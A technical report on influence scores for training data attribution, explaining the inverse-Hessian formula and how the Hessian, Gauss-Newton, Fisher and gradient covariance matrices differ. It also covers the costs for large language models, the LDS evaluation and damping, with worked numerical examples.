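# The Hessian, Fisher information and gradient covariance in influence estimation, and their cost for large models

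## Influence scores and the matrix inside them

An influence score estimates how much one training example, such as a labelled photograph or a page of web text, changes a trained machine-learning model's behaviour. That behaviour might be the model's error on a test image or the probability it assigns to a sentence. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled data and to trace a wrong answer back to the training examples that contributed to it.

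The standard formula uses the inverse of a matrix to compare the gradient from the training example with the gradient from the output in question. The matrix describes how the average loss over the training set curves around the trained model. A laptop can compute this matrix for a small statistical model, but for a language model with billions of parameters it is too large to store. Practical methods differ mostly in what they use instead.

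A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The *loss* measures how badly the model does on one example. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The *gradient* of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training takes many small steps against the gradient, averaged over batches of examples, until the average loss stops falling. At an exact minimum, the average gradient over the training set is zero, although the gradients of individual examples generally are not. Removing one example therefore generally makes the average gradient of the rest nonzero, and the minimum shifts a little. An influence score estimates how that shift changes a chosen output.

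### Leaving one example out

The *query* is the model output, or the loss on it, that someone wants to trace to its sources in the training data. The most direct way to learn how much a training example matters to a query is *leave-one-out retraining*, which means deleting the example, retraining the model, and comparing the query's loss under the two models. This requires a complete training run for every example tested, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) rules it out for large language models.

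Statisticians had a way around this long before large neural networks existed. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator, such as an average or a fitted coefficient, as a function of the data and studied its first derivative to learn how sensitive the estimate is to small changes in the data. Around 1980, Cook and Weisberg used such derivatives as diagnostics for regression, on problems as small as 24 data points and ten parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to deep learning. They worked out how the trained parameters respond to an infinitesimal change in an example's weight in the training loss, then extrapolated to estimate the effect of deleting the example.

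### The derivation

The argument needs only calculus. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) keeps it short by differentiating the condition that holds at the minimum.

Write θ for the parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and J(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples. Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise J. Now add a small extra weight ε to one example z, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the new objective:

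J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original training problem. At ε = −1/n the example's own share of the average disappears, which is the same as removing it. Since θ(ε) is a minimum for each value of ε, the gradient of the objective is zero there:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate both sides with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term gives the matrix of second derivatives of J, multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. This matrix is the *Hessian*, H. The second term gives two pieces by the product rule, and one of them still carries a factor ε, so it vanishes. Writing g for the gradient of the loss on z at θ₀, what remains is

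H θ′(0) + g = 0, and so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ g.

Giving the example more weight therefore moves the parameters along −H⁻¹g. Removing it corresponds to ε = −1/n, which moves them by +(1/n) H⁻¹g to first order.

The last step is the chain rule. Let q be the gradient of the query's loss at θ₀. A small move in the parameters changes that loss by the dot product of q with the move, which gives

change in query loss on removing z ≈ (1/n) qᵀ H⁻¹ g.

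Most authors drop the factor 1/n because it is the same for every example and does not affect the ranking. The influence score is then qᵀH⁻¹g, where q is the query gradient, H⁻¹ is the inverse matrix, and g is the training gradient. Signs vary between papers because Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, while others report the effect of removing it. With the sign used here, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the query's loss. The tutorial *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* calls such an example helpful, and one with a negative score harmful.

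A simple example shows how good the approximation can be. If a model with a single parameter is fitted to a hundred numbers with mean 50 by squared error (half the squared distance to each number), the best parameter is the mean and the Hessian is 1. If one of the numbers is 149, its gradient at the optimum is 50 − 149 = −99, and the formula gives a predicted change in the mean of −99/100, or −0.99, when that number is deleted. The true change is exactly −1, so the error is 1%, and it shrinks as the dataset grows.

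The derivation makes two assumptions. The training loss must be strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that H has an inverse and only one set of parameters minimizes the loss. Training must also have reached that minimum, so that the gradient in the second equation is zero. Neural networks violate both assumptions, and practitioners usually modify H before inverting it.

The loss must also have useful second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested influence scores on a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose hinge loss consists of two straight lines. The second derivative of a straight line is zero, so the Hessian held no information about how close an example lay to the kink where the lines meet, and the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they computed the scores with a slightly rounded version of the loss, predicted and actual changes correlated at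 0.95.

### What the matrix changes

Leaving the matrix out, which is equivalent to setting it to the identity, reduces the score to qᵀg, the *gradient dot product*. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) relates this score to how the query's loss would change if the finished model took one more training step on the example. The score takes little compute, but it omits the influence of the other examples, which also affect the result of a full retraining. If the extra step raised their losses, further training would undo most of it.

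A model with two parameters illustrates the difference. Let the Hessian be diag(100, 1), so the average training loss curves a hundred times more sharply along the first parameter than the second. Let the query gradient be (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (10, 0), and example B has gradient (0, 2).

| | Training gradient | Gradient dot product | After multiplying by H⁻¹ | Influence score |
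| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |

The gradient dot product ranks A first, five times ahead of B. The influence score ranks B first, twenty times ahead of A.

In a training set of a thousand examples, removing A alone leaves the average gradient out of balance by 10/1000 = 0.01 along the first parameter. The curvature along that parameter is 100, so moving it by 0.0001 restores the balance (100 × 0.0001 = 0.01). Removing B alone leaves a smaller imbalance of 0.002 along the second parameter, but the curvature there is 1, so that parameter has to move by 0.002. The query's loss is equally sensitive to both parameters, so removing B changes it twenty times as much as removing A.

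The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions that the rest of the dataset strongly constrains. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. An example with a modest gradient in a direction that hardly any others constrain can therefore have more influence than one with an enormous gradient in a direction that thousands constrain.

The same reversal occurs in real data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s and compared the full score with versions that lacked one component. Pixel values are never negative, so neither is the dot product of two images. Without the matrix, the sign of the score therefore depends only on the labels, so every training 7 counts as helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful. With the matrix, many of the harmful examples were 7s. These images were so different from the test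 image, by the model's measure, that including them in training lowered its confidence in the right answer. Rescaling the gradient dot product could not have identified them, because the dot product has the wrong sign for these examples.

That experiment used a linear model with a convex loss, where the formula's assumptions hold. It shows that the matrix matters when it is the right one. How much an approximate matrix matters in a deep network is a separate and harder question.

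### One matrix for every query, and no room to store it

The Hessian in the formula is an average over the training set, taken at the final parameters. Its definition does not include the query or the particular example z, so an analyst can compute it once per trained model and reuse it for every query. For example, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, compute one compact decomposition of an approximate Hessian and use it for all their queries.

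Because H is symmetric, one can also save computation by multiplying the query gradient by the inverse first, then taking the dot product of the result with each training gradient. Comparing one query against a million candidate examples then takes a million dot products but only one *inverse-curvature product*, the name used here for the inverse matrix applied to a single vector.

The full matrix is too big to store for a large model. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 7 billion rows and columns, or 4.9 × 10^19 entries. At four bytes each, they would take about 200 exabytes, or 200 million one-terabyte drives. Storing only half of it, which is enough because the matrix is symmetric, would still take about 100 exabytes. By comparison, the gradient of a single example takes 28 gigabytes.

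Forming and inverting the matrix is an even bigger obstacle than storing it. According to Koh and Liang, this takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters. With 7 billion parameters, the p³ term alone is about 3.4 × 10^29, which would take a machine performing 10^18 operations a second roughly eleven thousand years. By contrast, Koh and Liang's logistic regression on all ten handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, and its Hessian would take about 250 megabytes to store.

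Every influence score for a large language model involves a substitution. Some methods approximate the product H⁻¹q without building H. Others replace H with a related matrix that has a more convenient structure, such as the Fisher information or the gradient covariance. This report calls all of these matrices, including H, *curvature matrices*. Each substitution raises the question of whether the scores still predict anything.

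### Measuring whether a score is right

Leave-one-out retraining seems like the obvious test of the formula. It retrains the model without one example and compares the actual change in the query's loss with the predicted change. Koh and Liang did this with good results. For the ten-digit logistic regression, trained on 55,000 images, predicted and actual changes matched closely over the 500 most influential examples. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged, the correlation over the 100 most influential examples was 0.86.

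Both tests, however, were run under conditions that favor the influence formula. Logistic regression with a strictly convex loss has one minimum, so it reaches the same parameters however it is trained. In the convolutional network test, training continued from the existing parameters after the example was removed. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, call this a warm start, and note that the influence formula approximates it more closely than the usual cold start from fresh random parameters. For a neural network, the two can lead to quite different parameters.

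Retraining from a cold start adds noise because the initial parameters and the order of examples are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that a second run on identical data will generally produce a different model. The difference in query loss between a run with an example and a run without it therefore combines the example's effect with random variation between the runs. One example among n carries a weight of 1/n, so its effect is tiny, and the random variation does not shrink with n in the same way.

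Nguyen and colleagues measured how severe this problem is. They trained small convolutional networks with and without individual examples, drew 50 sets of parameters for each version (five late checkpoints from each of ten runs), and tested whether the average effect of a removal differed from zero. With random initial parameters, the mean p-value over all pairs of training and test images was 0.331 for 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 for 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A typical pair therefore showed no detectable effect. Fixing the initial parameters and varying only the order of the data lowered the mean to 0.025 for the digits, but only to 0.487 for CIFAR-10. A few pairs did show a consistent influence, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attributions only for those. These training sets were very small, and a single example ought to matter more in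 them than in a web-scale corpus.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, compared leave-one-out scores for the same examples across different random seeds, data orders and batch sizes. The correlations were all below 0.15. Because the leave-one-out scores used as ground truth are this inconsistent, a low correlation between them and an influence score is weak evidence that the influence score is wrong.

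Most recent work therefore removes many examples at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure that has become standard, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). To compute it, one draws random subsets of the training set, each a fixed fraction of the whole, trains a model on each subset, and records its output on the query. One also predicts each output by summing the influence scores of the examples in the subset, with signs chosen so that a larger sum predicts a larger output. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many queries. It is 1 when the scores rank the subsets perfectly and about 0 when they carry no information.

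Training on random subsets gives a higher signal-to-noise ratio than removing one example at a time. If 10,000 training examples have additive effects of similar size and mixed sign, the outputs of models trained on random halves of the set will vary by about fifty times the effect of one example, while the noise of each run stays roughly the same. Averaging over repeated runs on the same subset reduces that noise.

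Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, computed the LDS for subsets of many sizes and found that the correlation fell sharply for every method they tried when the subsets lacked just one example. At other sizes, the methods' ranking mostly stayed the same. One would expect this pattern if the problem with single removals lay largely in the measurement rather than in any particular method.

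The LDS depends only on ranks, so it does not penalize a method whose scores are all ten times too large. It also assumes that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences, which fails when, for instance, two near-duplicates can each substitute for the other. Removing half the data is a much larger change than the infinitesimal reweighting in the derivation, so a high LDS is evidence that the formula extrapolates well, which the derivation alone does not guarantee.

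Computing the LDS also takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each one 5 to 100 times, depending on the task, for a total of 500 to 10,000 training runs. The largest model in their experiments was a version of GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. Wang and colleagues report an LDS of around 0.5 in many of their settings from a single trained model, and often 0.6 when they average the scores from several models, which gives a sense of what counts as a good result.

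## Four matrices that are often confused

Researchers commonly replace the Hessian in an influence score with one of three related matrices: the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Fisher information or the gradient covariance. Each has as many entries as the Hessian, so the substitution alone saves no memory, but it avoids second derivatives of the network. It also removes the negative eigenvalues that a Hessian can have, which are negative curvatures along the matrix's principal directions. For most language models, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher information are the same matrix. The gradient covariance is usually different, but papers on data attribution have called it "Gauss-Newton", "Fisher" and "Hessian".

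A network turns an input into a list f of raw outputs. A classifier has one output per class, called a *logit*. A language model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word. The *softmax* function converts logits into probabilities p by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The *cross-entropy* loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Let D be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, with one row per output, and let A be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For a gradient g, the *outer product* ggᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ.

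| Matrix | What it averages over the training examples | Can it have negative eigenvalues? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hessian, H | Second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters | Yes |
| Gauss-Newton matrix, G | DᵀAD | No, if the loss is convex in the outputs |
| Fisher information, F | ggᵀ, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions | No |
| Gradient covariance, C | ggᵀ, with the labels in the data | No |

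### The Hessian is the Gauss-Newton matrix plus a residual

The parameters affect the loss only through the outputs. Differentiating twice with the chain rule therefore gives two terms for each example, and averaging them over the training set gives

H = average of DᵀAD + average of Σₖ eₖ∇²fₖ = G + R.

Here eₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output k. For half the squared error, it is the prediction minus the target. For softmax with cross-entropy, it is the predicted probability of class k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. The matrix ∇²fₖ holds the second derivatives of output k with respect to the parameters. G therefore keeps the curvature of the loss and treats the network as linear, while the residual R contains the network's curvature, weighted by the errors eₖ.

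A network with two weights shows what R can do. Let the output be w₂·ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. Take x = 1, w₁ = w₂ = 1, a target of 0, and half the squared error as the loss. The output is 1, so the error is also 1. Written row by row, the matrices are

G = [1, 1; 1, 1], R = [0, 1; 1, 0], H = [1, 2; 2, 1].

The eigenvalues of H are 3 and −1, and those of G are 2 and 0. The loss curves downward along the direction in which one weight grows while the other shrinks, so inverting H would reverse the sign of that direction's contribution to the influence score. G has no curvature in that direction. If the target is 1 instead of 0, the error is zero, so R vanishes and H equals G.

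Hong and colleagues list three conditions under which R is small or harmless. The first is that the errors on all training examples are near zero, which makes R near zero too. The changed target meets this condition.

The second condition is that the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. R is then zero within each layer's own block of the matrix, and only the entries that pair weights from different layers can be nonzero. In the example above, R has zeros on its diagonal and ones off it. Martens (2020), in *New Insights and Perspectives on the Natural Gradient Method*, makes the stronger claim that for ReLU networks the Hessian equals G wherever the Hessian exists. The two-weight network is a counterexample. Martens's expansion of the Hessian includes the curvature of the activation functions but omits the multiplication of one layer's weights by the next layer's, which couples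 w₁ and w₂. The within-layer result is still useful because most large-scale methods discard the entries between layers anyway. Even this result does not strictly hold for transformers, the standard architecture for language models, because their attention layers also apply a softmax.

The third condition is that the network is very wide. If its initial parameters are suitable and the learning rate is small, its outputs stay close to a linear function of the parameters throughout training, so ∇²fₖ is close to zero.

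A language model does not meet the first condition either, since no model can predict the next word of a web page with certainty. But if its probabilities match the true frequencies of what follows each context, its errors average to zero over the possible continuations, and with enough data R approaches zero too. This is probably a better reason to neglect R in a large pretrained model than any of the three conditions, although it holds only to the extent that the model is well calibrated.

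Even where R is not negligible, optimisation researchers often prefer G to H. Martens argues that curvature from the network itself changes sign easily as the parameters move, and is therefore less trustworthy than curvature from the loss. Each example's contribution to G also has no negative eigenvalues, so contributions cannot cancel one another, and a subset of the data gives a steadier estimate of G than of H. This steadier estimate is also useful in attribution, where researchers want to avoid averaging over a trillion tokens. It is less clear that Martens's argument applies to attribution. Hong and colleagues caution that R contains real curvature information, and that it can be unimportant in optimisation and still matter for influence scores, which are derived from the full Hessian.

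In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) justify using G by redefining influence as how the parameters would respond to an added example if a penalty kept them and the model's outputs close to their current values. G plus a damping constant is the exact matrix for calculating this response, even if training stopped early.

### Why the Fisher information equals the Gauss-Newton matrix

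To estimate the Fisher information F, one draws a label for a training input at random from the model's predicted probabilities, ignoring the actual label, and computes the gradient of the loss for the drawn label. The estimate is the average of the outer products of these gradients over many draws and inputs.

For softmax with cross-entropy, a short calculation shows that F equals G. Let u be the vector with a 1 for the drawn label and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − u, so the parameter gradient is Dᵀ(p − u). When labels follow the probabilities p, the average of u is p, and the average of uuᵀ is diag(p), the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying out then gives

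average of (p − u)(p − u)ᵀ = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for F and G. The loss is minus the correct label's logit plus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The label appears only in the first term, which is linear in the logits, so its second derivative is zero. The second derivative of the other term is diag(p) − ppᵀ, whatever the label. Both F and G are therefore the average of Dᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)D.

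Martens proves the equality for any exponential-family probability model, provided that the network outputs the model's natural parameters. Squared error with a Gaussian model is another such case.

The proof counts the softmax as part of the loss. If we instead count it as the last layer of the network, the relevant output is the probability b of the correct label, and the loss is −log b, whose second derivative is 1/b². The Gauss-Newton matrix for each example is then (1/b²)∇b∇bᵀ. This equals the loss gradient, computed with the actual label, times its own transpose, so the average over examples is the gradient covariance C. It is therefore formally correct to call C a Gauss-Newton matrix.

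*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two ways of dividing the computation. The usual one gives the exact Hessian when the network's outputs are linear in the parameters. The other is exact only when the exponential of the negative loss is linear in the parameters, which is a much stricter requirement.

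Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give a more precise reason to reject the second division. Neglecting R is justified because R goes to zero as the errors do. In the second division, the slope of −log b takes the place of the error. This slope is −1/b, which has size at least 1 when b is a probability, so the neglected term need not vanish however well the model fits. Kunstner and colleagues propose narrowing the definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix to exclude such cases.

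### Sampled labels and actual labels

A model with a single parameter is enough to separate C from F. Let the parameter be the logit itself, so that the model predicts label 1 with the same probability p for every example. The gradient is p − 1 when the label is 1 and p when it is 0. Drawing labels from the model gives

F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The logit is linear in the parameter, so R is zero and F, G and H all agree. If a fraction r of the actual labels are 1, the gradient covariance is

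C = r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p².

| Actual labels | Predicted probability of 1 | F (= G = H) | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half are 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 90% are 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| All are 1 (memorised) | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

In the first row, the model is confident and often wrong. The actual labels often produce large gradients that would be rare if the labels were drawn from the model's predictions, so C is more than four times F. In the second row, the prediction matches the label frequency, so C equals F. In the third row, the model has nearly memorised its labels, so every actual gradient is tiny and C is 99 times smaller than F. An influence score divides by this value, so using C in place of F would make the score 99 times too large.

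Kunstner and colleagues base their critique on these discrepancies. Machine-learning researchers usually call C the *empirical Fisher*, a misleading name because it suggests that C estimates F from samples. The labels in the data are not sampled from the model's predictions, so more data does not bring C closer to F unless the model is right.

Kunstner and colleagues show that C and F agree near a minimum of the training loss only if two other conditions also hold, which a common defence of substituting C for F omits. The model family must contain the true distribution of labels, and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find it. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to two-class problems that violated the first condition and found that C could be very different from F even at the exact minimum. Those classifiers were at least 85% accurate, against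 73% for the one that satisfied the condition, so high accuracy is not evidence that C is close to F. A network flexible enough to satisfy the first condition tends to fail the second, because it can memorise the training set. When it does, its gradients and C shrink towards zero, but the Hessian generally does not.

Away from a minimum, the problems are different. Martens takes the loss ½θ², where the gradient is θ, the Fisher information F is 1 and the gradient covariance C is θ². Dividing the gradient by C gives a step of 1/θ, which grows without limit as θ approaches the minimum at 0. Kunstner and colleagues also trained linear models on small standard datasets, using steps preconditioned by each matrix. C worked well on one dataset. On another, its steps had the right direction but a poor length, and on a house-price regression they eventually pointed almost opposite to those from F.

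The objection about step length has little force in attribution, because an analyst computing influence scores takes no optimisation steps, and a rank-based test such as the LDS ignores any factor common to all the scores. However, the factor between F and C differs between directions. Suppose the model in the third row has a second parameter governing labels that are coin flips, which it predicts at 0.5. Both matrices have the entry 0.25 for that parameter. Inverting F gives the memorised direction about 25 times as much weight as the coin-flip direction, while inverting C gives it 2,500 times as much. A difference of that size can easily reorder the training examples.

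A better reply is that large pretrained language models may come close to the second row of the table. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, for example, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters for two passes over 160 billion tokens. The model cannot have memorised most of that text, and pretraining rewards well-calibrated probabilities. The argument is much weaker for a model fine-tuned for many passes over a small dataset. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on sets of invented facts and point out that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes on any token the model predicts with confidence.

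C is also more convenient, because methods that store the gradient of every training example already have everything they need to compute it. Kunstner and colleagues observe that F need not take more computation, because a single label drawn for each input gives an unbiased estimate. That is true in optimisation, but an influence score needs the actual-label gradients anyway, so F requires a second backward pass, which can be limited to a sample of the data.

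Kunstner and colleagues suggest that C often works well in optimisers because it measures how much gradients vary between examples, so dividing by it damps the noisy directions. One can adapt this idea to attribution. If training gradients vary widely along some direction, then two gradients that agree along it are weak evidence of a connection. This would make C a sensible way to measure similarity between examples, but not an estimate of what happens on retraining, which the derivation of the influence score requires. Kunstner and colleagues conclude that F is the safer choice in virtually all cases, and the replies do not overturn that conclusion on theoretical grounds. A later section examines the evidence on how much accuracy the substitution loses in practice.

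### Centred and uncentred covariance

Strictly speaking, a covariance matrix describes variation around the mean. To compute it one subtracts the average gradient ḡ from each gradient before taking outer products. Attribution methods generally skip the subtraction, so C is really an uncentred second moment:

C = centred covariance + ḡḡᵀ.

In the first row of the logistic table, the average gradient is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The uncentred value of 0.41 is therefore the sum of the centred covariance, 0.25, and the squared mean, 0.16. The centred covariance is the variance of the labels, which is 0.25 whatever the model predicts, so centring does not turn C into F.

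At an exact minimum, the average gradient ḡ is zero and the two versions agree. If training stops before reaching a minimum, they differ only along the direction of ḡ, which is one direction out of billions. For F, the two versions agree at any parameter values, because the average gradient is zero when labels are drawn from the model.

### Tokens and sequences

In a classifier, one example has one label. A training sequence for a language model contains a prediction at every token, often thousands in all, and its gradient is a sum of contributions g₁, …, g_T from T positions. One can take the outer product of each contribution and add up the results, or add up the contributions first and take the outer product of the total. These give different matrices:

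(Σₜ gₜ)(Σₜ gₜ)ᵀ = Σₜ gₜgₜᵀ + cross terms gₛgₜᵀ for s ≠ t.

Grosse and colleagues consider two extremes. If the contributions are independent with mean zero, the cross terms average out, and the sequence-level matrix is T times the average per-token matrix. If the contributions are identical, it is T² times the average per-token matrix. Real directions in parameter space fall between these extremes. Grosse and colleagues expect directions related to grammatical roles to behave almost independently from token to token, and those related to a document's topic to be correlated over long stretches. No single rescaling can correct for both. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, a token-level matrix rescaled for independence could underestimate the curvature along a topic direction by up to a factor of 1,000, and its inverse would overweight that direction by the same factor.

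Sampled labels don't remove the problem with the way software usually splits the gradient. The draws at different positions are independent, so the cross terms in F average to zero if the gradient is split by *prediction*, with one piece for the loss on each token. But software usually splits it by the *position* at which a layer's weights act, and those pieces remain correlated because gradient from the loss on one late token flows back through the attention layers to many earlier positions. Recovering F therefore requires adding over positions before taking the outer product.

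As a compromise, Grosse and colleagues approximate F with EK-FAC, a compact layer-by-layer method that estimates the matrix's principal directions and eigenvalues separately. They estimate the directions as if tokens were independent, then the eigenvalues from gradients summed over the whole sequence. The labels are sampled, but the model's input is always the actual text, even where the two differ, because the definition of F takes inputs from the data.

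Grosse and colleagues also insist on summing the loss over tokens, whereas much training code averages it. Averaging over a sequence of T tokens divides the loss, its Hessian and each gradient by T, but it divides the outer product of the gradient with itself by T². The outer products are then too small by a factor of T relative to the Hessian. If every sequence had the same length, this would change only the overall scale, but in a corpus of mixed lengths it shrinks the contribution of long documents more than that of short ones.

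### Which matrix each method really inverts

The term "empirical Fisher" has two meanings. Kunstner and colleagues explain that statisticians tend to use it for the matrix called F here, which takes its inputs from the data and its labels from the model. Machine-learning researchers call F the Fisher and use "empirical Fisher" for C, though some call C the Fisher as well. Implementations of the same algorithm can also use different matrices. Kunstner and colleagues report that third parties have reimplemented K-FAC, the predecessor of EK-FAC, with actual labels instead of sampled ones, and that the 2018 paper that introduced EK-FAC also used actual labels. Grosse and colleagues sample the labels from the model.

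*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for storing compressed gradients, is a clear example of the confusion. It approximates the Hessian by stacking the gradients of all training examples into a table, multiplying the table's transpose by the table, and adding a damping constant. It calls the result the "damped Gauss-Newton matrix". But the gradients use actual labels and are summed over the tokens of each sequence, so the product is a sequence-level gradient covariance, apart from a factor of n. The paper attributes the same formula to Grosse and colleagues, but their matrix is F.

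They also attribute it to three methods that store compressed gradients: TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar. Yu and colleagues instead list EK-FAC and LoGra as "Fisher-based", and TRAK and TrackStar as "GGN-based" (generalised Gauss-Newton). For a model trained with softmax and cross-entropy, the two terms should refer to the same matrix. The methods actually differ in their choice of labels, their treatment of tokens and, in TRAK's case, the function they differentiate.

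Park and colleagues, who developed TRAK, work with the log-odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the probability of that label. Write φ for the gradient of the log-odds. The cross-entropy gradient points exactly the opposite way and is 1 − p times as long. Three matrices then differ only in the weight they give to each example's φφᵀ:

| Matrix | Weight on φφᵀ | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
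| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gauss-Newton, with the log-odds as the output | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Gradient covariance | (1 − p)² | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| TRAK | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Park and colleagues start from the first of these, which for two classes is also the Fisher information, but drop the weights because they found that these had little effect on the estimates. The resulting matrix, used in TRAK, is neither a Gauss-Newton matrix nor a gradient covariance of the loss. Compared with the Gauss-Newton matrix, it counts memorised examples far more heavily relative to uncertain ones, whereas C counts them far more lightly.

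*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoGra and calls its matrix the Hessian throughout. The sample code collects the gradients and the statistics for the matrix in one backward pass through the ordinary training loss, which implies that the matrix is computed from the actual labels and is therefore a gradient covariance. Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, call their matrix a "Hessian approximation". Yu and colleagues list TrackStar under Gauss-Newton but implement it with the second moment of per-position cross-entropy gradients, which is a token-level gradient covariance.

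| Work | Name used for the matrix | Matrix inverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Koh and Liang | Hessian | Hessian |
| Grosse and colleagues | Gauss-Newton Hessian | Fisher information, approximated by EK-FAC |
| Park and colleagues (TRAK) | Generalised Gauss-Newton | Second moment of log-odds gradients |
| Choe and colleagues (LoGra) | Hessian | Gradient covariance, judging by the sample code |
| Chang and colleagues (TrackStar) | Hessian approximation | Token-level gradient covariance, as Yu and colleagues implement it |
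| Li and colleagues (LoRIF) | Damped Gauss-Newton | Sequence-level gradient covariance |

The distinction has affected how researchers interpret a result on diffusion models, which generate images by learning to predict the noise in a corrupted picture. The noise is the training target. One group found that its influence scores improved when it replaced the true targets with zeros. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that this changed the group's curvature matrix only because the matrix was a gradient covariance. With a squared-error loss, the targets do not appear in the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the substitution would not have changed it.

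## Singular matrices, damping and directions of low curvature

Computing an influence score requires the inverse of a curvature matrix. For a neural network, that inverse either does not exist or greatly magnifies small errors. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue. The size of the constant can matter as much as the choice of matrix, because heavy damping reduces an influence score to a gradient dot product.

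### Where flat directions come from

Each eigenvalue σ of a curvature matrix is the curvature along one principal direction, and multiplying a gradient by the inverse matrix scales its component along that direction by 1/σ. If σ is zero, the direction is flat and the matrix is *singular*, meaning it has no inverse.

Counting eigenvalues explains many of the flat directions. For a classifier with K classes, each example adds at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues to the Gauss-Newton matrix G, so n examples add at most n(K − 1). In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) measured the Hessian of an image classifier with 28 million parameters and 50,000 training examples. With ten classes, G would have at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so more than 98% of its directions would be flat.

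That limit does not constrain a language model trained on trillions of tokens, but network architectures also create flat directions. In the two-weight network w₂·ReLU(w₁x), doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged, so its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue when the error is zero.

Papyan found that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues lie near zero, with a few large outliers and sometimes some negative values. The outliers came from G, while the eigenvalues near zero came mostly from the residual R, the part of the Hessian that G leaves out. Replacing H with G therefore mainly changes the small eigenvalues, which have the most weight in the inverse.

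Inverting the Hessian amplifies noise in directions of low curvature. Take the earlier example with Hessian diag(100, 1) and add a third parameter with curvature 0.0001. Suppose sampling error gives both the query gradient and the gradient of example A a component of 0.01 along the new parameter. This adds only 0.0001 to their dot product of 10, but it adds 0.0001/0.0001 = 1 to A's influence score, which was 0.1. If the estimated curvature were −0.0001 instead, the error would subtract 1.

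Negative eigenvalues can make influence scores depend heavily on how long the solver runs. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to compute inverse-curvature products from the Hessian for models that take both images and text. They used conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that assumes positive eigenvalues. The largest score was 0.19 after 10 iterations, 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160. None of the ten top-ranked training examples after 10 iterations were in the top ten after 160.

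### Damping and the pseudo-inverse

Damping replaces a curvature matrix M with M + λI, where λ is positive and I is the identity. A direction with eigenvalue σ then has weight 1/(σ + λ) in the inverse. The *pseudo-inverse* keeps the weight 1/σ for nonzero eigenvalues and gives flat directions, where σ = 0, a weight of zero. Because rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny numbers, software treats every eigenvalue below some threshold as zero.

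| Eigenvalue | Weight in the plain inverse | With damping of 0.01 | Pseudo-inverse, threshold 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99 | 0 |
| 0 | undefined | 100 | 0 |

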